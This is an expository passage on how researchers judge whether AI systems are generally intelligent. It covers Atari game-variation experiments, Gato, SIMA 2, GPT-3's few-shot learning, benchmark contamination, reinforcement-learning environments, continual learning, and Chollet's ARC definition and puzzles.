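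In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which most of the changes made the games easier. They made the changes by editing the console's memory while the games were running. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball.

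After the programs had trained on 17 games for 200 million frames, Blüml and colleagues tested them, without further training, on about thirty variations of those games. Every type of program did markedly worse overall. *Pong* shows why. The computer opponent always moves its bat towards the height of the ball, so a program can work out the ball's position from the bat's. In the original game, this earns as much reward as watching the ball, so training doesn't favour one over the other. Once the opponent stands still, its bat no longer indicates where the ball is.

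About 130 people were tested on 15 of the games for comparison. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that chased them constantly, and clearly worse at *Ms. Pac-Man* with a new maze. IMPALA, which handled the changes best of the programs that learned directly from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

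This is good evidence that a program can score highly without having learned the game the way a person would. It is weaker evidence about how fast programs can adapt, because the people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the programs' weights were fixed. The results also varied more than the paper's title suggests. IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average across the variations, and a program that worked with lists of objects instead of pixels lost only about 20% overall.

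### One network for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Its developers converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into a single kind of sequence, and trained the network to predict what came next. The context determined whether Gato produced a sentence or a movement.

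Gato learned mostly by imitation. For games and simulated robots, it imitated other programs, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own task. Gato therefore depended on the same kind of task-by-task preparation as DQN, but it combined the results in one program.

Gato's developers also held back four tasks from training to see whether learning the other 600 would help with them. Demonstrations of the new tasks were too long to fit in a prompt, so the developers fine-tuned the weights on a limited number of them and compared the result with a network that had no earlier training. The earlier training helped with some of the new tasks, such as balancing a pole in simulation, but not with Atari *Boxing*, although Gato had learned dozens of other Atari games. A network can therefore do many tasks with one set of weights and still learn fairly little that helps it with a new one.

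### Games absent from training

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, fine-tuned to play three-dimensional games (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). Gemini already had a great deal of knowledge about the world before this training. SIMA 2 takes the screen image and instructions such as "Craft a stone axe" as input, and controls the keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning, in seven commercial games and three research environments.

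General knowledge alone was not enough for this kind of play. Without the fine-tuning, the same small model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The fine-tuned SIMA 2 played those games nearly as well as experienced humans.

The SIMA Team then tested SIMA 2 on two games left out of its game training. In *Minecraft*, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1, which had no general-purpose model. The internet is full of advice about *Minecraft*, so Gemini had probably already learned a lot about the game. *ASKA*, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, is a better test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game, though it involves gathering wood, building and fighting, much like the training games. SIMA 2 also did better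 than SIMA 1 in *ASKA*.

For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but never these two. After reading instructions about the controls and basic mechanics, they succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of the *ASKA* tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching a beginner's performance but warns against a close comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the program more often explored badly. The beginners also improved so quickly that the team stopped counting them as beginners after two or three tasks.

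SIMA 2 could improve at *ASKA* as well, but by training on its own attempts. In one experiment, Gemini scored recordings of SIMA 2's attempts at a fixed set of tasks, using a scale from 0 to 100, and the developers retrained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. After several rounds, its scores passed 50, the threshold for success, on the whole set. In a fuller version, Gemini also generated the tasks. People no longer had to demonstrate the new game, though they had designed the procedure and adjusted Gemini's scoring to agree with human judgments.

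In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on games the models had no special training for. They propose measuring general intelligence by how well a system learns the games people could invent and enjoy, with more weight on games people are more likely to create and spread. This resembles Legg and Hutter's measure, except that the weights depend on human taste instead of the length of a computer program.

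The first version contains 100 simple games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the computer game shop Steam. A language model wrote the code for each game, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections, which took about half an hour per game. The researchers keep 90% of the games private so that developers cannot train models on them.

The study compared seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 106 people who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. The models received a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes. They were too slow to play live, so the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score, and the models took at least 12 times as long as the people.

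Ying and colleagues calculated the 8.5% as a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. The models typically reached 10–30% of the human level on most games but made almost no progress on the other 30–40% of games, each of which was scored as 1%. A model that scored 27% on 65 games and 1% on another 35 would have a geometric mean of about 8.5% but an ordinary average of about 18%. People did far better by either measure. Slow reactions do not seem to be the main reason the models fell behind, since they did little better on puzzles and turn-based games. They had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved. Their makers have since released stronger models, so the result applies only to the models of early 2026.

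In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules and some sample play into code, then used that code for Monte Carlo tree search. The model translated the rules into formal ones, a job people had done for the competition programs.

### One design or one trained system

People may call a game-playing program general because one design can learn many games, as DQN's could, or because one trained system can play a game it has never encountered. The practical difference is how much training a new task requires. DQN needed no new code for a new game, but it needed weeks' worth of play and a score to learn from. That much practice is feasible on an Atari simulator, which runs up to 100 times faster than the console and can restart after every mistake. It is a poor way to learn to run a mine, where practice is slow and some mistakes kill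 people. A trained system that can use what it already knows avoids much of this training, so the results on *ASKA* are more relevant to AGI than a much higher score on *Breakout*.

A system that practises by itself, as SIMA 2 did in *ASKA*, falls between the two. Its weights change through training on the new game, and both readings of "without task-specific training" rule out such training if people arrange it. But people also get better at games by practising, and nobody counts that against their general intelligence. If a system could decide for itself that it needed practice, find a safe way to get it and judge its own progress, the training would be part of its ability to learn. SIMA 2's developers still arranged most of this.

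## GPT-3 and language models given only a prompt

SIMA 2 could attempt unfamiliar games partly because its developers built it on Gemini, a general-purpose model. The idea that such a model could do new tasks without further training became prominent in 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on dozens of tasks, including translation, quiz questions and arithmetic, without changing any of its 175 billion weights.

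Until then, the usual way to get good results from a language model was to fine-tune it for each task on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues noted that people can usually do a new language task reasonably well after a short instruction or a couple of examples. They gave GPT-3 the same kind of instructions and examples in its prompt.

### Zero, one or a few examples

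The paper defines three settings by the number of solved examples in the prompt:

- **Zero-shot:** an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- **One-shot:** an instruction and one example.
- **Few-shot:** as many examples as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

"Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples, but the training data may have included thousands of them. All three settings also give the model some help when it is used, so success in them can satisfy only the weaker reading of "without task-specific training or design".

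In one of the tasks, GPT-3 had to remove stray symbols from a word. A one-shot prompt, put together from examples in the paper, looks like this:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The correct continuation is "reciprocal". Brown and colleagues call this adaptation to the prompt "in-context learning". Training a model to predict text can produce it because text is full of small repeated tasks. If a web page lists English words with their French equivalents, a model that uses the pattern will predict the next French word better than one that doesn't. Training on many such pages therefore favours weights that let the model use patterns in the preceding text.

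The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on five tasks. The quiz scores come from Brown and colleagues' summary, and the rest come from the detailed results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
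| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reversing a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These scores are out of date, and current models add five-digit numbers reliably. But in 2020, GPT-3's TriviaQA score matched or beat those of systems that were fine-tuned for the task and also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 added small numbers perfectly but lacked a dependable method for larger ones. This failure was less complete than the scores suggest, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If a model had an independent 62% chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, it would get about 9% of the answers right.

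The examples in the prompt helped more in some tasks than in others. In TriviaQA, they could not supply the facts, so they presumably helped mainly by showing what sort of answer to give. In the symbol task, the score rose eightfold between the zero-shot and few-shot settings. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 learned such tasks from the prompt, because the tasks are artificial and unlikely to appear in the training text. However, the instruction was to unscramble letters that were already in the right order, so the examples may have raised the score partly by making clear what the task was.

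Brown and colleagues left open how much of GPT-3's performance was new learning. They describe a range of possibilities, from recognising a task that was already in the training data to learning a skill from scratch. Translation is closer to recognition, since nobody can learn French from twenty sentence pairs, while using an invented word after reading its definition is closer to learning from scratch. They add that it is also unclear which things people learn from scratch.

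### The claim that these models are already general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave in-context learning as a main reason to say that AGI had arrived. They argued that a system limited to tasks its engineers chose in advance is narrow, even if it is trained on many of them at once, whereas a language model can attempt any task a user can describe. In one of their examples, a user defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and asks the model for some.

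They also pointed to the range of topics, languages and kinds of input that the models could handle. They admitted that the models made up citations and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it could run many kinds of program. Like Musser, they treated the generality of a system as separate from how well it performs.

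The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the claim the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), grouping it with many earlier breathless predictions. But Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks have since argued in *Nature* that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous reports in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

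Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that a single model with fixed weights can do an enormous variety of things, which DQN could not. It is harder to establish whether the model can do tasks it was not trained for, because its training data may have contained examples of so many tasks. They also point out that a person who passes a law exam can usually do a range of legal work, but developers often tune a model to the exact types of question on the exam, so passing is weaker evidence that the model can do that work.

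### Copies of the test in the training data

The simplest worry is contamination, meaning that the training data may contain test items or close variants of them. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining was too expensive. Instead, they marked every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. This marked more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. They also searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating rather than recalling.

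This is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 had not simply memorised the tests. But a search for identical wording can miss a paraphrased question, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. Test material can also reach a model indirectly, through datasets derived from a benchmark.

Removing every copy of the test questions from the training data would still not make the tasks new to the model. The data might not include "23 times 18" but still include millions of other multiplications. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that performance depends on familiarity in less direct ways.

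### Common numbers and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models calculate better with numbers that are common in their training data. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the researchers used GPT-J-6B, a smaller model from the research group EleutherAI. They counted how often each number appeared in the model's 800 gigabytes of public training text, then gave it 5,000 multiplication problems with two worked examples in the prompt.

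GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the answers right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number in the problem was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. Where its overall accuracy was 88.2%, the gap was 16.8 points. It was also more than 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. A model that had learned the ordinary method of multiplication should be about equally accurate with two similar numbers.

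Common numbers also tend to be small or round, and anyone finds it easier to multiply by 10 than by 87. Some of the gap may therefore reflect difficulty, though this does not obviously explain the case of 24 and 23. The model could also generalise when the method was very simple. Converting decades into years only requires putting a zero on the end, and after eight examples the model did this almost perfectly and the gap nearly vanished.

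The effect is weaker in later models but has not disappeared. In 2024 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. It did much better than earlier models at tasks such as decoding simple ciphers, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text than when it was unlikely text. Outside researchers cannot repeat Razeghi and colleagues' count for today's leading models, because the developers do not publish the training data.

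### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Another method is to take a task that models do well and change one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks and four models, including GPT-4. In one task, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where 8 is followed by 10, so 35 + 44 is 80 instead of 79. Another used a made-up version of the programming language Python that numbered the items in a list from one instead of zero. In a third, the models had to judge whether opening moves in chess were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

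Each altered task could be solved by the same method as the original, so a model that had learned the general method should have done about as well on both. To check that the models had understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues also gave them a much easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that only worked in the usual version.

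People would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least at first, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself mean that a model is reciting. The altered tasks were not necessarily new either, since base 9 and rearranged chess pieces both appear on the internet. The experiment compares more familiar tasks with less familiar ones, but a drop in accuracy on the less familiar ones still matters for a model that is supposed to handle whatever a user can describe.

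Later experiments found smaller effects of the same kind in reasoning models. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 hard mathematics problems so that the original solution methods no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini fell by about 16 points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Strong evidence on the other side came in 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year and need long, original solutions. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical about current models, cite this result as evidence of real progress. They add that it came in a field that the training data covers well.

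### Practising for the kind of test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare the model for the test, for example by training it on many other multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They are concerned that it makes comparisons between models misleading, but they do not regard it as cheating, since it is a reasonable way to make a model useful.

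Researchers tested more than fifty openly available models on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and one of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, those released after November 2023 did clearly better than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. The advantage had apparently come from more practice at that kind of question, whether or not their developers had intended this.

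The study also examined "emergence", the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models had scored no better than guessing on the multiple-choice benchmark, while large ones did well. After the same practice, the small models began to improve too, and the ability no longer appeared suddenly. The small models' earlier scores had partly measured whether they could handle the multiple-choice format.

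The result makes a high benchmark score weaker evidence that a model can do untrained tasks, even when developers have checked carefully for copies of the test questions. It does not mean that all progress since 2023 is an illusion, because the models in the study were far weaker than today's and practice questions cannot explain a new proof. Chollet and colleagues describe a related form of contamination in the ARC puzzles, which Chollet had designed to prevent such preparation.

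### Reinforcement learning on purpose-built tasks

The question became more pressing in 2025 and 2026 because laboratories began training models on very large numbers of purpose-made tasks. Brown and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that useful language systems might need to take actions towards a goal instead of only making predictions, and had listed reinforcement learning as a possible route. To train a language model this way, developers usually prepare a starting situation, such as a folder of faulty code, along with an instruction, a set of tools and an automatic check on the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the steps it took in successful attempts more likely. The Atari programs learned in much the same way, but a single language model practises thousands of different tasks and starts with a broad knowledge of language.

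The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave unusually detailed training figures in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025). DeepSeek trained the model with about 85,000 task prompts and generated more than 1,800 separate environments for practising tool use. In one task, the model has to plan a trip that satisfies a list of conditions on hotels, restaurants and cost. Such a plan is hard to find by guessing, but a program can easily check it.

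*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a smaller collection, of 1,535 training tasks for models that work through a computer's text terminal. Its developers compared every task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check is much more careful than GPT-3's. However, the tests include three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks, so a model trained on this collection has practised the general kind of work it is tested on. A search for overlapping items cannot settle whether the test tasks still count as unseen.

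#### The case that it is task-specific training in bulk

Critics argue that training on thousands of tasks produces thousands of prepared skills but no general ability to learn new ones. Kriuk similarly argues that scale produces only "broader narrow intelligence".

More specifically, Chollet and colleagues find that current reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the subject well enough and the answers can be checked automatically. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks for another subject takes expensive specialist work. In the earlier arithmetic, each new field therefore adds to *g*, the cost of preparing a general system for another task, even if tasks within that field then cost little.

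DeepSeek's results provide some support for this. A version of its model trained with reinforcement learning only on programming and web search did no better than the starting model on three benchmarks of using other tools.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning adds fewer new abilities than the scores suggest. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when allowed up to hundreds of attempts. Training had made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. That can still be very valuable, since an assistant that succeeds once in 200 attempts is of little use.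 The models tested were also small by current standards.

#### The case that wide training produces transferable skills

The opposing view is that practice on enough varied tasks teaches methods that work elsewhere, such as breaking up a problem, checking an intermediate result or recovering from a failed command. People also acquire general skills by doing particular things. Wang and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model stays general after further training because it still relies on the broad internal representation it learned from predicting text. This conceptual point does not establish how well any particular skill transfers.

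Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested transfer more directly in an early experiment, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They sorted more than 60 language datasets into 12 kinds of task, fine-tuned a model on instructions for all the kinds but one, and tested it on the one left out, so that practice on translation or summarising, for example, could not directly prepare it for a test of logical inference. Their model was smaller than GPT-3 but beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. The same training made the smallest models they tried worse at the kinds of task left out. Transfer therefore depended on model size as well as the variety of the training.

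Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can also improve a model's performance on others. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia trained a model called AceReason-Nemotron on mathematics problems alone, and the larger version's score on a programming benchmark rose by almost six points. When DeepSeek trained its starting model only on the artificial environments, the model improved on three tool-use benchmarks where training on programming and search had not helped. The environments did not come from those benchmarks, but they exercised similar skills.

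Skills transfer mostly between tasks that have a lot in common, though more varied training helps them transfer further, so the evidence fits neither view in its extreme form. A laboratory could learn more by leaving a whole field of work out of training, as Wei and colleagues did, and measuring how much practice the model then needs in that field. The model is getting better at learning if each new field takes fewer purpose-built tasks than the last, but if the number stays the same, the laboratory is just training many separate skills.

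### After the conversation ends

Even when in-context learning works well, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so what the model picks up from a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends. A user who spends an hour explaining how her company handles refunds has to explain it again the next day or paste in a saved explanation. A new employee would need the explanation only once, and would gradually learn from experience which customers and exceptions cause trouble.

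Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier knowledge. In a 2025 essay explaining why he did not expect AGI soon, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared language models' lack of this ability to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student plays once, makes mistakes and leaves, and the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Patel argued that no instructions would be good enough to teach someone the saxophone this way.

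A language model given only a prompt does not retain what it learns from that prompt. Critics say this makes it less self-sufficient, because someone must notice what it has learned, write it down and supply it again, which is task-specific help. It also limits the model on long jobs, where everything it needs to remember has to fit in the prompt. GPT-3's prompt and answer together could hold only 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text, roughly 1,400 words. Some current models can take in a million tokens or more, enough for several long books, but months of work at a company would fill even that.

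The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its new experiences, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, because the same weights store both. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers also have good reason not to let every conversation change a model shared by millions of users, since a mistake or a malicious user could affect all the others.

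Most current memory systems therefore do not change the model's weights. ChatGPT and Claude can save notes from earlier conversations, and coding assistants often keep a file about the current project. When a new task begins, the software adds notes that seem relevant to the prompt. The model can then use them through in-context learning, so nobody has to repeat the explanation. This works well for facts and preferences, such as a refund limit of £50, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. It fails if the model did not save the information or the software does not find the note.

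Other researchers are trying to make lasting changes to the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write study notes and fine-tune itself on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with about 33% after training on the passage alone. Nobody had to write the notes for the model, but the researchers designed the procedure and chose the passages. As the model trained on more passages, it began to forget earlier ones.

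## Chollet's definition and the first two ARC puzzle tests

A language model's test score depends on both how well the model learns and how much its developers prepared it, and the two effects cannot be separated from the score alone. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for this preparation, along with a set of puzzles to measure intelligence under that definition. Chollet and colleagues now use it to define AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve new problems "for which it was neither explicitly designed nor trained". AI systems have since solved nearly all of the 2019 puzzles and most of a harder set from 2025, so it is possible to check how well the puzzles prevented preparation from raising scores.

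### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) contrasts two old ideas of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, in a later researcher's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Most of the field followed Minsky and measured skill at chosen tasks. Chollet argues that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or giving it more training data.

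He illustrates this with a lookup table. A program stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Chollet thought the game-playing systems of the time were not very different. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years' worth of the battle game *Dota 2* before it beat top players, in a version restricted to 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

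People tend to overrate such systems because skill indicates intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it. With a chess program, the general ability may have belonged entirely to the engineers. Similarly, in the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved a type of geometric problem found in intelligence tests, but Evans had first worked out how to solve such problems.

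Chollet does not object to producing skill through large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge when skill is the only goal. His comparison of neural networks to lookup tables holds up less well now, because later language models did better than chance on most of the tasks whose rules researchers had changed. He had allowed that neural networks might generalise more strongly, but said that high scores on known tasks could not show that they did.

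### New to the machine or new to its makers

A task can be new to a program without being new to the people who built it. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations that the system has not met "system-centric generalisation". An image classifier has it if it recognises cats in photographs that were not in its training data. "Developer-aware generalisation" is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. It in effect counts the developers' knowledge as part of the system. When a program written specifically for draughts plays its first game, the game is new to the program, but the engineer who wrote it already knew draughts.

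On this view, testing a system on more tasks does not help much if the developers know the tasks in advance. Even new levels of a familiar video game are a weak test, because developers can produce unlimited training data if the software that generates the levels is public.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new examples of a well-defined task, such as recognising cats in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations across a whole area of activity, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. He reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks that make up human experience.

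Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible agent. Chollet rejects this because people are specialised too. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore measures general intelligence over tasks that matter to people, though someone still has to choose those tasks.

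### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His formula has four main ingredients:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks over which the system can learn to do well enough. People assign each task a value.
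- **Priors** are the part of a task's solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn the task. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. If a fast learner has understood after ten lessons, another ninety identical lessons add nothing to its experience. They do add to the experience of a slow learner that needed them.
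- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the solution has to go beyond the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a small example, which shows that the shortest summary of past experience can leave out something needed later. A program has to label points on a line, and its training data are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

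To put numbers on these quantities, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did, but writes it as *H*. *H*(*a* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when it has *b* to work from. For one task,

priors = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)] / *H*(solution)

difficulty = *H*(solution | simplest training solution, initial system) / *H*(solution)

Both lie between 0 and 1. Experience is the total of the new information gained at each step, also divided by *H*(solution). The intelligence of a system is then

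*I* = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

where ω is the value of the task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and the sum runs over every course of training *C* that brings the system to that level, weighted by its probability *p*(*C*).

Suppose two learners are certain to master a task for which ω and θ are both 1 and the difficulty is 0.5. Both start with a tenth of the solution. The quick learner needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The slow one needs 0.9 and scores 0.5. If an engineer builds the complete solution into a third system, roughly as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, its priors rise to 1 and the difficulty falls to 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

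The formula has the same problems with Kolmogorov complexity as Legg and Hutter's. It leaves out computing time and money, which became important once AI systems began to cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. It can also rank a novice above an expert who reaches the same standard, though an employer would usually prefer the expert. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

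### The design of the puzzles

A fair comparison requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet based his test on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know innately or learn very early. It has four parts:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
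- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The test assumes these priors and is meant to exclude everything people learn later, such as language, arrows or the concept of a cat. Psychologists have not agreed on the exact list, but stating the assumptions makes it easier to see when a system has an advantage.

Chollet called the puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and they are now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, usually about three, that demonstrate a rule. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the whole output grid, with two attempts allowed. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files represent as the digits 0 to 9. Every puzzle has its own rule. The following small puzzle, invented here as an illustration, has the same format:

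```
            Input       Output
Example 1   2 2 0 0     3 3 0 0
            2 2 0 0     3 3 0 0
            0 0 0 3     0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0

Example 2   0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
            0 4 4 4     0 1 1 1
            0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0

Test        0 0 0 5     ?
            8 8 0 5
            0 0 0 5
            0 0 0 5
```

A solver can begin by treating 0 as background and each group of touching cells with the same colour as an object. In the first example, a square of 2s turns into 3s and the lone 3 disappears. This could mean that 2s always become 3s, or that the upper object takes the colour of the lower one. Neither rule explains the second example, where the colours are different and the lower object changes. In both examples, the larger object takes the colour of the smaller one, which then disappears, so the test output is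 a column of four 8s on an otherwise empty grid.

A program with the rule "find the single coloured cell and give its colour to the other object" would also get both examples right. It would fail the test, where the smaller object has two cells, so the puzzle shows generalisation difficulty on a small scale.

ARC's designers intended some of the public puzzles for training, so that a system can learn the format and the Core Knowledge, and they keep other puzzles hidden for scoring. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. Because the examples give the solver a lot of information, even a perfect score would meet only the weaker reading of "without task-specific training or design", which allows instructions at the time of use.

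### From program search to o3

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public ARC competition, in 2020, by solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. His program searched for a sequence of grid operations that turned every example input into its output, then applied it to the test input. For the small puzzle above, it might try "find the objects", "keep the largest" and "recolour it", among many other combinations. With 100 operations there are 100 million possible sequences of four, so the search becomes impractical for long sequences. The search also depends on the operations the programmer included, which are priors in Chollet's sense.

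GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and in 2024 its much larger successor GPT-4o solved about 5%. That year Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, a competition with a million dollars in prizes. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the first contest. The leading teams relied on test-time training, which lets a model's weights change while it is solving a puzzle. A typical version works as follows:

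1. Before the contest, the developers fine-tune a fairly small language model on public puzzles and others like them.
2. When a hidden puzzle arrives, the software turns its examples into practice puzzles. With three examples, it can hide the output of each in turn and use the other two as demonstrations.
3. It makes more practice material by rotating and reflecting the grids and by swapping colours consistently. Three practice puzzles in eight orientations with ten colour schemes give 240.
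4. It trains the model briefly on this material.
5. The model answers the real test input several times, often in different orientations, and the software submits the answers that come up most consistently.
6. The software discards the changes to the weights before the next puzzle.

This is training on the task itself, but nobody supplies any information about the puzzle beyond the examples every solver gets. In Chollet's terms, steps 2 to 5 turn a small amount of experience into skill. But people set up the procedure in advance, and most of their help with puzzles of this kind came in step 1.

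On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a much higher score for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model solved 75.7% of a hidden set of puzzles at a cheaper setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize first estimated the cost per puzzle at about $20 for the cheaper setting and about $3,000 for the more expensive one, but later raised the second estimate to perhaps $30,000. Paying a person to solve the same puzzle would cost a few dollars.

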